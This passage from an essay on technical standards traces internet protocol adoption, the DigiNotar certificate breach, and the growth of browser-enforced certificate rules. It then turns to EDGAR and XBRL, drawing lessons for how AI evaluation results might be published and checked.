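| Inter-domain multicast, for sending one stream to many networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| WAP, for early mobile phones | No | No | No | No | Failed |

Multicast failed even though it was open in every way. Every router between the sender and the receiver had to support it, and the network companies that would have had to pay for this did not stand to gain. WEP was partly closed and badly designed, but people adopted it because it was the only protection for Wi-Fi and each network could install it independently. Thaler and Aboba therefore rank usefulness and gradual adoption as the most important factors in a protocol's success. They argue that open specifications and code matter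 when rival protocols are otherwise similar, and that an open maintenance process has little effect on early success.

Two internet engineers made these ratings in retrospect, based on their own judgement. They rate IPv4's process as open, which is hard to reconcile with Russell's account of a small circle of contractors unless they mean IPv4's later maintenance. They also cite an open process as one reason the login protocol RADIUS beat its rival TACACS+, although they record that RADIUS's process was not open at first.

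TCP/IP's openness is hard to separate from the public money behind it. The Berkeley code was free because the government had paid for it. Government money also shielded TCP/IP's designers from the commercial and diplomatic disputes that slowed OSI. The 1983 changeover depended on ARPA's power over its contractors and on the network's small size. According to Thaler and Aboba, neither IPv4 nor its competitors could spread gradually, but the network still had few enough computers to change them all in one day.

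In *OSI*, the network engineer Chiappa (2013) broadly accepts Russell's history but thinks it gives too little weight to TCP/IP's head start, since a larger network is more useful to join. Arthur's model would predict the same. By the time OSI products were ready, many users would have lost more by leaving TCP/IP than they gained from OSI's more complete design.

In my view, free, working code did more for TCP/IP than open participation did, and subsidies paid for much of that code. IPX, which was available in the same period and arguably better designed at first, had no free code and lost to TCP/IP. This is only partial evidence, because IPX also had no government agency supporting it, so the comparison cannot show what free code would have achieved without ARPA.

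### Security flaws in mail and routing

Openly published specifications could still contain serious mistakes. The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, published in 1982, allowed a sending computer to supply any address as the sender's, and the receiving computer had no way to check it. Anyone who read the specification could see this flaw. But the users were a fairly small community, and forged mail was not yet a large problem.

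Engineers added the missing checks in stages. SPF, first published in 2006, lets the owner of an internet domain list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM added digital signatures in 2007, and DMARC, published in 2015, lets owners tell receivers what to do with mail that fails these checks. Adoption was slow because senders gained little from publishing a list until receivers consulted it, and receivers could not safely reject unlisted mail while many legitimate senders had published nothing. In February 2024, 42 years after the original protocol, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use these checks.

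Routing had a similar weakness. Under the Border Gateway Protocol, first published in 1989, each network announces which addresses it can deliver to, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. The protocol has no built-in way to verify these announcements. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route. The route leaked abroad, and for about two hours much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan.

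Since 2012, address holders have been able to sign records stating which network may announce their addresses. Checking routes against these records catches many accidental errors, but it verifies only the origin of a route, so an attacker can still invent a path that ends at the right network. A later extension, BGPsec, verifies the whole path. It protects a route fully only if every network on the path uses it, so the first adopters gain little, and few networks have adopted it.

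These flaws did not stop the protocols from spreading. Thaler and Aboba explain that attackers usually ignore a protocol until it is popular enough to be worth attacking, so early success is weak evidence of security. The web, for example, became popular before it could protect credit card numbers. A benchmark could have a similar problem, because developers have little reason to game a test until customers and investors care about the score.

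A flaw is easier to repair if the designers left room for changes. The Wi-Fi standard was flexible enough for engineers to replace WEP, and a second version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, fixed technical problems in the first. Mail and routing were harder to repair because many independent organisations had to adopt the repairs before they worked well.

### The short address and the slow spread of IPv6

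IPv4 addresses are 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. This was far more than the network's designers expected to need, and the limit became a problem only after IPv4 had outgrown its original purpose. The choice of 32 bits looks more like what Liebowitz and Margolis call second-degree path dependence, an error that people could not reasonably have foreseen, than an avoidable mistake.

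The IETF defined IPv4's replacement, IPv6, in the mid-1990s. Its 128-bit addresses removed the shortage, but a computer that uses only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, reports that engineers explored designs that would have accommodated IPv4 unchanged but found none viable. Networks therefore had to run both protocols or translate between them.

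Many engineers expected the shortage of IPv4 addresses to force a switch to IPv6. According to APNIC's *What drives IPv6 deployment* (2018), nobody predicted that the internet would keep growing while those addresses ran out. Network address translation (NAT) made this possible by letting many devices share one address. A household or company could install NAT without coordinating with anyone and benefit immediately, whereas much of IPv6's benefit depended on others adopting it too. NAT thus made it easier to keep using IPv4, while the converters between direct and alternating current had helped users switch away from the older system.

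Existing networks had also invested heavily in IPv4. Newer networks had invested less in it, and some, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, adopted IPv6 on a large scale. APNIC argues that the slow transition is not a failure, because each company was reasonably balancing its own costs. That may be true, but in Farrell and Saloner's theory, individually reasonable decisions can still produce a transition that comes too late for users as a whole.

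Google measured under 1% of its users on IPv6 in mid-2012 and close to 20% in June 2017 (CircleID, *Landmark IPv6 Report Published*, 2017). The share has since grown by between three and four percentage points a year, and it first passed half on 28 March 2026, when it reached 50.10% (Ford, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, 2026). APNIC's worldwide figure for April 2026 was lower, at 42%, probably because APNIC weights each country by its estimated number of internet users.

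IPv6 adoption varies widely by country. Ford gives 73% for France and 4% for Egypt. Brazil reached 60% on 28 October 2026, according to APNIC data reported in Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*.

IPv6's share of traffic can be much lower than its share of users. In China, 77.38% of internet users were active on IPv6 in December 2025, but it carried only 34.55% of traffic in June 2026, according to the Xinhua report *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (宫, 2026). In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, the veteran network engineer Bush (2026) objected that Google's users are not representative of the internet, and pointed to a large exchange in Seattle where IPv6 made up about 10% of traffic. One exchange is not representative either, but the example shows how much estimates of IPv6 adoption depend on what people count.

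Website operators have often adopted IPv6 without deciding to. In August 2026, 54.27% of 5.3 million website hosts supported both IPv4 and IPv6, up from 41.35% in January 2022. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* attributes much of the increase to a few large hosting companies that provide IPv6 by default. The change in mail security also sped up when a few large companies acted. A few firms that control defaults can apparently reduce the waiting that Farrell and Saloner described, but users then depend on those firms to choose well.

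### Ossification and how to prevent it

Engineers usually leave room in a protocol for later additions, such as a field that can hold new values. Over time these extension points can stop working even though nobody has changed the specification. Engineers call this ossification, and it happens in steps:

1. The specification tells equipment to ignore any value it does not recognise.
2. For years, everyone uses the same few values.
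3. A manufacturer makes a firewall or server that wrongly rejects all other values. It works with everything in use, so nobody notices the fault, and the equipment spreads.
4. Engineers introduce a new value, and some connections fail.
5. Users blame the new software, because the old software still works. Its developers withdraw the feature or find a way around the fault.

Honda, Nishida and colleagues measured part of this problem in *Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?* (2011). They sent messages with an unfamiliar TCP option through 142 networks in 24 countries and checked whether the option arrived. Equipment along the way removed it on 14% of paths for ordinary web traffic, 6% for encrypted web traffic and 4% for a port with no assigned use. No path blocked the opening message because of the option. Most of the study's volunteers came from the IETF community and related research projects,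 and 41 of the networks were in Japan, so the percentages may not hold for the internet as a whole.

Even a small failure rate can keep a new protocol feature from being widely deployed. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) compares two additions to TCP. Multipath TCP, which sends data over several routes at once, falls back to ordinary TCP if equipment blocks it, so people can use it wherever it works. TCP Fast Open, which shortens the start of a connection, had to work almost everywhere, and the very few paths that rejected it were enough to prevent its general deployment.

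In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a browser was supposed to send the number of the newest version it supported, and the server to reply with the newest version they both supported. But many servers dropped the connection when they received an unfamiliar number, so the designers of TLS 1.3 had to abandon this method and indicate the version in another way.

Ossification also made email harder to fix. SPF had to store its lists of permitted servers in the domain name system, the internet's directory. Old software might not handle a new type of record, so SPF's designers put the lists in a general-purpose text record. Thomson and Pauly note that new record types could not be used safely until a standard way of handling unknown ones was widely used.

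Their main remedy is to use extension points regularly. Mail programs encounter new header fields all the time, so one that could not ignore an unfamiliar field would fail quickly and its makers would fix it. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) describes a way to get some of this benefit when there is nothing new to add. GREASE reserves values that will never have a meaning, and a browser picks some at random and offers them alongside its real options. Servers are supposed to ignore these values, so a faulty server fails at once, before many people have installed it.

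Choosing the dummy value's position at random can hide faults. Suppose a faulty server fails only when the value is in one of four possible positions. If the browser chooses a new position for every connection and retries once after a failure, the user sees an error only one time in 16, and the fault may go unnoticed. Benjamin therefore suggests that a browser keep the same positions for a whole software release. This tests fewer cases, but a server that fails will fail every time.

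GREASE has exposed faults in TLS, but Thomson and Pauly warn that it exercises only a small part of an extension mechanism and that nobody has shown how well it works more generally. For example, it could not have protected the old TLS version numbers, because a browser that announced a meaningless "newest version" would have misstated what it supported. Thomson and Pauly also recommend fewer extension points, so that each gets more use, and encrypting messages so that equipment along the way cannot interfere with them.

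Engineers can sometimes restore an ossified extension point. Some domain name system (DNS) servers could not handle an extension called EDNS, so developers made other software turn it off when communicating with them. In 2019 the main software makers and operators agreed to remove this workaround on a single day. The change took a great deal of coordination and made a small number of outdated servers unreachable to most users.

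A shared format for AI test results could ossify in a similar way. If every harness reports only an accuracy score, the programs that read the results might reject a file that also records how often the model refused to answer. Evaluators could guard against this by regularly including dummy fields in their files, which would expose faulty programs while there were still few of them.

### What one success can prove

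TCP/IP shows that a protocol with a free specification and free code can become a worldwide standard. OSI shows that wide participation and government mandates are not enough for a protocol to succeed, and multicast shows that even full openness is not enough. But these cases cannot show how much openness improves a protocol's chances, because people tend to study the protocols that became famous.

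Studying only successful protocols can be misleading. Suppose engineers release 100 open protocols, of which five succeed, and 20 closed protocols, of which two succeed. The closed protocols have the higher success rate, 10% compared with 5%, but a historian who studied only the seven successes might conclude that openness helps, because five of them are open.

Thaler and Aboba include failures, which makes their review more useful than a list of successes. But they chose the cases themselves, writing that many others would have been equally good and that for brevity they included only enough to justify their conclusions. Their sample therefore cannot give a success rate. A stronger study would start with every protocol engineers proposed in a given period, rate how open each one was initially, and follow them all for the five to ten years that Thaler and Aboba think it takes to recognise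 a failure. This would be easier to do with AI benchmarks, which are numerous and often come into and go out of use within a few years.

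## The history of certificate authorities

Engineers made it safer to send credit card numbers over the web by introducing certificates. The system they built resembles AI evaluation more closely than internet protocols do. Private companies vouch for websites, audit firms examine those companies, and a few browser makers decide which companies to accept.

### What a certificate does

Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message, but it doesn't show who is at the other end. Someone who controls a network could intercept a customer's request for a bank's website, set up an encrypted connection in the bank's name and read everything the customer typed. Engineers call this a man-in-the-middle attack, and web certificates exist to prevent it.

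A certificate is a file that links a website's name to a public key, a number that anyone can use to check the site's digital signatures. A company called a certificate authority confirms that the applicant controls the name, then signs the file. When a browser connects, the site's server sends the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks the name, the dates and the authority's signature. It accepts the signature only if the authority is on a list that came with the browser or operating system, or if a listed authority has vouched for it.

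The site owner chooses and pays the certificate authority, much as companies that issue bonds pay for their own credit ratings. The browser maker keeps the list of authorities that the browser trusts. Visitors bear most of the risk, but they never choose an authority and rarely know which one they are relying on. Because browsers accept certificates from every listed authority, a site owner gains little by paying for a more careful one.

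A listed authority can also vouch for any site in the world. Even if a bank buys its certificate from the most careful authority, criminals can impersonate the bank with a false certificate from the most careless one. Hundreds of companies were issuing certificates by 2011, according to *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), which the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom wrote after one of those companies, DigiNotar, was breached.

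If 100 authorities each had an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Halving either the number of authorities or the risk at each one would lower it to about 39%.

### The early choices

Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, designed the web's first widely used encryption protocol, SSL. The version it released in 1995 had serious flaws, and Netscape replaced it the next year. The IETF later took over the protocol and renamed it TLS.

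Netscape adopted X.509, a format from 1988, for the certificates. X.509 came from the OSI family of standards, which lost to TCP/IP, and its designers had intended it for a worldwide official directory. The directory never appeared, but X.509 survived because it was available when Netscape needed a certificate format.

RSA Data Security, which supplied Netscape with encryption technology, ran one of the earliest authorities in the browser's list and spun it off as VeriSign in 1995. Being listed early gave VeriSign a considerable head start, because a certificate is of little use until most visitors' browsers accept it, and a new authority had to wait for people to install browsers that listed it. VeriSign bought its main early rival, the South African company Thawte, in 1999.

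Browser makers also had to decide which authorities to admit, and they came to rely on auditors. In 2000 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and its Canadian counterpart published a set of audit criteria, WebTrust for Certification Authorities. The European standards body ETSI published a rival standard the same year. Microsoft was requiring audits by 2001, and in 2004 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, became the first to review them publicly, according to Sleevi's *Whats Wrong With the Ecosystem*.

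In a WebTrust audit, the authority's managers make a written claim about their controls, and the auditor tests a sample of transactions and gives an opinion on the claim. De Bruijn's *Independent Auditors' Report* (2008) gives such an opinion on the Dutch authority DigiNotar. De Bruijn, of the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), found that some certificates lacked a "business category" field, but otherwise accepted the managers' claim that their controls over keys and certificates were effective. He also warned that such controls have inherent limits, so errors or fraud could go undetected.

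### The DigiNotar breach

A group of Dutch notaries founded DigiNotar in 1998. It sold certificates for ordinary websites, for legally binding electronic signatures and for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's own certificate system. After the breach, first DigiNotar and then the Dutch interior ministry hired the security firm Fox-IT to investigate. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the firm's final report, reconstructs what happened.

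An intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011. The servers that signed certificates were in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN lock and two sets of doors, but other company computers could reach them over the network. The intruder reached them on 1 July, issued the first false certificate on 10 July, and gained control of all eight certificate servers. DigiNotar kept most of its logs on the same machines, and the intruder tampered with them, so a lack of suspicious entries could not rule out misuse.

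Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. Its interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), lists the names on them, which include Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and several rival certificate authorities.

DigiNotar's staff discovered the fraud on 19 July, when they restored a daily automated check that had stopped working. They revoked the false certificates they could find, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month believed they had contained the problem. But they had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's subdomains, and Prins reported that its serial number was not in DigiNotar's records.

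Attackers began using this certificate on a large scale on 4 August. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. The count only roughly indicates the number of victims, because several people can share an address and one person can use several. The attackers could probably read victims' Gmail, and could then have used it to reset their passwords on other services.

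Many browsers checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid. As was normal at the time, the server returned "good" for any serial number it had no record of, so it approved the false Google certificate 654,313 times.

The attack was discovered because Chrome contained an extra list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. Most other companies' sites had no such protection. Fox-IT found signs that attackers may have used other false certificates on a smaller scale.

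Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its list within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had known of false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, nobody knew how many existed, and attackers were using them. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the government certificates that DigiNotar issued. Mozilla dropped the exemption when the government, after a review, could no longer vouch for them. The government took over DigiNotar's operations on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

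### The audits DigiNotar had passed

On 1 November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's management system met two ETSI standards. The certificate was to run for three years, with annual checks. The government auditor Dirkx (2012) records in *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* that the latest audit report dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in.

Prins found basic faults. One username and password gave access to all the certificate servers, and the password was weak. The public web servers ran outdated software, and none of the servers he investigated had antivirus protection.

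*Evaluatie PKI* (IJzinga and Vlug, 2012), an evaluation for two Dutch ministries, explains how a company in this state could hold a valid certificate. It found that the audits covered management systems and that auditors examined the computers themselves only in samples. The national accreditation body had chosen this type of audit, so it accredited auditors to use a method that could easily miss technical faults. Auditors recorded departures from the standards, but in practice they did not withdraw certificates because of them. One important component went several years before anyone configured it properly.

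The certificate authorities hired their own auditors, under contracts that kept the findings confidential. The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, could demand the reports but usually asked for them only once a year, around August. According to Dirkx, OPTA had not yet requested the March 2011 report. He also found that the auditors never arrived unannounced and that every government body involved had relied on their judgement.

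Dutch law strengthened this reliance by presuming that an authority that met the ETSI standard also met most of the legal requirements. When OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration, the company's bankruptcy trustee objected that the auditors had never criticised the company for putting all its certificate servers in one network domain. OPTA's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) rightly rejected this argument on the grounds that a fault does not become acceptable just because an audit missed it, but the presumption had already caused harm.

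It is still unclear whether PwC did its job badly. Schultze (2011) started a discussion on Mozilla's policy mailing list titled *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*. In it, Jean-Marc Desperrier pointed out that the auditor might have been careless, DigiNotar might have hidden something, or a competent audit to those standards might simply have missed such faults. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and outsiders could not tell which was right without the full report. Schultze suggested requiring authorities to publish more than a one-page statement.

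Price competition is a poor explanation for DigiNotar's weak security. Daniel Veditz, a Mozilla developer, noted in a comment on Mozilla's announcement that DigiNotar's certificates cost about a thousand euros.

### Common rules and public logs

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of authorities and browser makers, had met since 2005. In November 2011 it adopted the Baseline Requirements, the first common rules for all publicly trusted web certificates. They cover how authorities check applicants, how long certificates may last and when authorities must revoke them. Drafting began before the DigiNotar breach, so the breach was not the only cause. The rules became binding in practice because browser makers required authorities to follow them.

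Mozilla also sought quicker action. In September 2011, it told all the authorities on its list to check their systems for intruders and confirm that nobody could issue a certificate without two-factor authentication, according to eWeek's *Mozilla Demands All CAs Audit Security in Light of DigiNotar SSL Breach*.

These measures still left site owners with no dependable way of learning that someone had issued a certificate in their name. Google engineers proposed a remedy called Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published in 2013. It uses public logs to which operators can add entries but from which they cannot secretly remove any:

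1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a nearly final version to several logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed and dated promise to publish it, usually within 24 hours. The authority attaches these promises to the certificate.
3. The log's software computes a fingerprint of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. The operator signs this top fingerprint.
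4. Anyone can ask for proof that the log contains a particular certificate. In a log of four certificates, A to D, the proof for C consists of D's fingerprint and the combined fingerprint of A and B, which together are enough to recompute the top one. A log with a billion entries needs only about 30 fingerprints.
5. When the log grows, the operator can prove in a similar way that the new version contains all the old entries in the same order.
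6. Site owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that nobody ordered.
7. The browser rejects any certificate that lacks promises from enough approved logs.

A dishonest operator could still show different versions of a log to different people, so observers need to compare the signed fingerprints they receive. The logs also don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and many small site owners never look at them. But a browser that enforced these rules in 2011 would have rejected the false Google certificate unless the attackers had logged it. If they had, Google could have found it within about a day.

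Authorities had little reason to log certificates voluntarily, since a log mainly exposes their mistakes. Chrome began requiring logging for one class of certificate in 2015 and for all new certificates in April 2018. Apple followed later that year, and Firefox in 2025.

### Free certificates

In 2014 most site owners still had to pay for a certificate and install it by hand, and many left their sites unencrypted. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority set up by Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others, opened to the public in December 2015 with free certificates that last 90 days. Software on the site's server automatically requests a certificate, Let's Encrypt sends back a random code, and the software places the code at an agreed address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the code there, it issues the certificate. The software repeats the process before the certificate expires.

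Let's Encrypt faced the same barrier as VeriSign's early rivals, because existing browsers did not list it. IdenTrust, an established authority, vouched for it, so its certificates worked in most browsers from the start. This worked like a converter in Arthur's model, since it let a newcomer use the network that older authorities had built.

The share of Firefox page loads that used encrypted connections rose from about 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020. Some of the credit belongs to Chrome, which began labelling unencrypted sites "not secure" during the same period. But Let's Encrypt used sponsors' money and a free, openly published protocol to solve a problem that audits and the threat of removal had not addressed.

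### Removing authorities and refusing auditors

DigiNotar was small, and some commenters on Mozilla's announcement wondered whether a large authority would receive the same treatment. Comodo, a much larger one, had issued false certificates in March 2011 after a breach in which the intruder left the same signature as at DigiNotar. Mozilla kept Comodo on the list. Comodo had reported the breach at once, and several commenters argued that punishing it anyway would teach authorities to hide their mistakes.

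Symantec bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010. By Google's count, about 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015 came from Symantec. In September of that year, Google found in the public certificate logs that Symantec's Thawte brand had issued an unauthorised certificate for google.com. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google's engineers quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec then admitted to another 164 for existing sites and 2,458 for domain names that nobody had registered.

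In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found over a hundred further suspicious certificates in the logs. An investigation then showed that Symantec had let outside partners issue certificates without proper supervision. Google estimated that at least 30,000 certificates were doubtful, while Symantec insisted that only 127 were faulty. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert later that year, and Chrome gradually stopped accepting the old certificates by October 2018. Browsers could therefore drop a large authority, but doing so took three years from the first discovery, compared with a few days for DigiNotar.

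Entrust lost its place among trusted authorities in 2024 after a series of violations of the Baseline Requirements, many of which it had explained in public incident reports. Google judged that Entrust had repeatedly promised improvements and not delivered them. Chrome rejected only certificates logged after a cut-off date in November 2024, so existing customers could keep theirs until they expired. In 2011, Mozilla's developers had considered rejecting certificates by date, but an attacker or a dishonest authority might have forged the date. Timestamps from independent logs later made this milder penalty much safer.

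Browser makers have been slower to act against auditors. In the 2011 mailing-list discussion that Schultze started, Lucas Adamski proposed suspending any auditor whose client suffered a breach after passing an audit, for six months the first time and for life the third. A former auditor in the discussion doubted that Mozilla could ever judge the profession's work from outside. PwC kept its standing, and that October Wilson (2011), who ran Mozilla's certificate programme, saw no reason to halt an application that PwC's Japanese office had audited, because the people and the criteria were different.

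In 2016, Mozilla stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office. The office had audited WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority that had backdated certificates to evade a security deadline. By 2020, Mozilla was also checking auditors' credentials. For audits under the ETSI standards, Mozilla (2020) required the national accreditation body to publish documents showing which standards the auditor could assess.

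### Shorter certificate lifetimes

A certificate describes the facts on the day an authority issues it, and it becomes less reliable with time because the site may change hands or a thief may copy its key. Revocation is supposed to cancel such certificates early, but it may fail when people most need it, as DigiNotar's "good" answers showed. An expiry date ends a certificate's validity without anyone having to send a warning.

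The Baseline Requirements originally allowed certificates to last 60 months. Browser makers wanted much shorter lifetimes, but most of the authorities that voted in 2017 and 2019 rejected proposals for a limit of about 13 months. Apple then announced that, from September 2020, Safari would refuse new certificates that lasted more than 398 days. Authorities had to comply to keep their certificates working on iPhones, so the limit took effect despite the votes.

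In 2025 Apple proposed limiting certificate lifetimes to 47 days. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstaining, among them Entrust. All four browser makers that voted supported it. Automation had made frequent renewal much easier by then, but the authorities also knew from experience that voting against the limit might not stop it.

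The maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026. According to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, when a site owner will need about eight certificates a year. By then, authorities will also have to confirm control of a site's name again if their last check is more than ten days old. Before the change, the limit was 398 days.

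Some customers will notice the change sooner. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025) tells staff to expect a 90-day limit from 31 December 2026, because their supplier is adapting to a separate Chrome policy.

### What did the correcting

Open results supplied much of the evidence, but most corrections happened because browser makers could reject certificates. That power was also largely why the results were open. Every authority described here that lost its trusted status lost it because a browser maker acted. Authorities accepted public logs and the 398-day limit because their certificates would otherwise have stopped working.

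Browser makers' power to remove certificate authorities worked badly without public records, though. In 2011 they took only days to remove DigiNotar, but attackers had already been using a false certificate for weeks. Public certificate logs later let Google and independent researchers catch Symantec's violations without waiting for an attack, and let anyone check Google's accusations. Publishing AI test results could supply similar evidence, but someone would still need the power to refuse a model or a certificate when the results were bad.

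These cases are few and include only failures that somebody noticed. They cannot show how many authorities behaved well because they feared removal, or how many mistakes the logs have missed.

There is a serious case against giving browser makers so much power. Ken Dawber, commenting on Mozilla's announcement, objected that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner" and punishing innocent DigiNotar customers without a fair hearing. Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place on Mozilla's list and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. This only partly answers the objection, because few users know the list exists, and switching doesn't help if all the main browsers make the same decision.

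This power also affects governments. Dirkx found that before the breach, the Dutch government did not know how many DigiNotar certificates its departments held or what they used them for. The government had to persuade Microsoft to delay an update in the Netherlands by a week so that public services could switch certificates. Dutch notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep their DigiNotar signature certificates until they had replacements, and lost. Their case was against OPTA rather than a browser maker, but it shows how much a sudden removal can harm people who did nothing wrong.

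Browser makers have commercial interests too. Google makes the most popular browser, runs its own certificate authority, operates several of the public logs and owns some of the world's busiest websites. It could favour itself in ways that outsiders would find hard to prove. The European Union responded in 2024 with a law that requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from authorities that EU governments supervise. Hundreds of security researchers had opposed an earlier draft because they feared it would stop browser makers from removing a dangerous authority. The final text lets browser makers take some precautions.

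Governments can abuse this control as well. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a certificate that let the government read their encrypted traffic, and Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked it. Giving governments the final decision would therefore replace one risk of abuse with another. Public evidence, published reasons and milder penalties such as the one for Entrust reduce the risk while keeping the power to act quickly.

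### Which early choices remain

| Early choice | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Netscape's SSL | TLS has replaced it; the IETF banned the last version of SSL in 2015 |
| The X.509 format | Still in use |
| Certificates that cost money and need manual installation | Free, automatic ones are widely available |
| Certificates that last for years | 200 days at most, falling to 47 in 2029 |
| Any listed authority can vouch for any site | Still true, though public logs expose misuse |
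| Authorities hire their own auditors | Still true, though browser makers can refuse an auditor |
| Audit findings stay private | Partly repaired by public statements and incident reports |
| Browser makers decide whom to trust | Still true |

Site owners can now publish a list of the authorities allowed to issue their certificates, and authorities must check the list before issuing one. The check prevents honest mistakes, but it would not have stopped the intruder at DigiNotar, who controlled the servers that would have run it.

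Most of the successful repairs could be introduced gradually. A browser maker could set a date after which new certificates had to meet a stricter rule, and old ones soon expired. Replacing the trust model is harder, because browsers, websites and authorities would all have to change. In 2012 IJzinga and Vlug described two experimental alternatives, neither of which the main browsers have adopted. DANE would let site owners publish their keys through the domain name system, and Convergence would let users choose who vouched for a site.

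Letting any authority issue certificates for any site was a tolerable risk when browsers listed only a few authorities, but it became dangerous as the list grew. This looks like an error that was hard to foresee in 1995, or second-degree path dependence in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms. The audit arrangement is harder to excuse, because accountants had long known that an auditor who depends on a client for fees has a reason to be lenient. Browser makers still let authorities choose and pay their own auditors, as they did from the start.

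## The history of financial reporting formats

Unlike DigiNotar, whose audit findings were confidential, large American companies have had to publish their accounts for decades. Since 2009 they have also had to supply the figures in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a free format that computers can read. Its history is a good test of how much openness achieves when companies can describe the same thing in different ways.

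### How company filings became free to read

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the stock market and collects listed companies' reports in a database called EDGAR. In 1989 it hired a private firm, Mead Data Central, to manage the database and distribute the filings. Mead also sold the filings through its own search service, for an estimated $240 to $360 an hour. Under the original contract, the government received only a microfiche copy, while the electronic records stayed on Mead's computers. This account comes from *SEC's EDGAR on Net, What Happened and Why* (1993), which the campaign group Taxpayer Assets Project wrote to celebrate its own victory, so it is hardly neutral about Mead or the SEC.

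Library organisations asked for online access in 1989, but gave up after the contractor said it could cost $18 million a year. The campaigners then spent two years recruiting people who wanted the data. The presidents of the American Economic Association and the American Library Association signed a letter in 1992, along with more than 200 others. Ten information companies, including America Online, joined the next year because cheap filings would help them sell their own services.

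Mead threatened to sue the SEC if it offered the public online access to EDGAR filings. The National Science Foundation got around this by buying the data from Mead at the commercial price and paying New York University and a nonprofit, the Internet Multicasting Service, to put it online. The filings became available in January 1994, according to *The EDGAR Project*, a study of how people used them. By the time of Erickson's (1995) editorial, *Bellying Up to the Public Trough*, the nonprofit had sent out 3.1 million filings, and reselling EDGAR data was a $250 million-a-year business.

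The SEC took over the free EDGAR service on 28 September 1995. The next day Carl Malamud, who ran the Internet Multicasting Service, warned that industry lobbyists were trying to have it shut down (Malamud (1995), *SEC Edgar Database May Not Last*). They failed, and EDGAR is still free.

As Pierson's theory would predict, Mead used its position to defend an arrangement that it profited from. But the arrangement lasted only about six years. Filings are cheap to copy, and a reader could switch to the free service without persuading anyone else to do the same, so Mead had little means of keeping users once somebody had paid for the first copy.

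### What a tag records

EDGAR's filings were still documents for people to read. To compare a thousand companies, an analyst had to copy out the figures or buy them from a firm that had already done so. XBRL makes this unnecessary by tagging each figure so that software can identify what it represents.

Suppose two invented companies report their revenue for 2025:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
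| Words on the printed page | Net sales | Total revenue |
| Tag | Revenues | Revenues |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2025 | 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| Unit | US dollars | US dollars |
| Value | 5,200,000 | 7,900,000 |

A program that looks for "Revenues" finds both figures, although their printed labels differ. The period and unit keep it from comparing a year with a quarter or dollars with euros. The tags come from a shared dictionary, or taxonomy, which defines each one and often cites the accounting rule behind it.

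The dictionary works only if companies check it for an existing tag before creating their own. The SEC's *Interactive Data to Improve Financial Reporting* (2009), the rule that made XBRL compulsory, gives the example of "gross profit" and "gross margin", two names for the same quantity. The dictionary has a tag only for "gross profit", so a company that prints "gross margin" should use that tag and change the label that readers see to "gross margin".

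If Company B instead invents a tag called "PlatformIncome", the program finds only Company A's figure. Company B's figure is still correct, its file is valid, and anyone can download it for free. XBRL's open specification defines how to write a tag but doesn't determine whether two companies will choose the same one.

### From one accountant's proposal to a federal mandate

In 1998, Charles Hoffman, an accountant at a firm in Tacoma, Washington, proposed a common way of tagging financial information based on XML, a general language for labelling data. The AICPA, the accountants' institute that also helped write the audit criteria for certificate authorities, paid for a prototype, and Hoffman's employer absorbed some of the costs. Hoffman described this in an interview for Journal of Accountancy's *XBRL* (2005).

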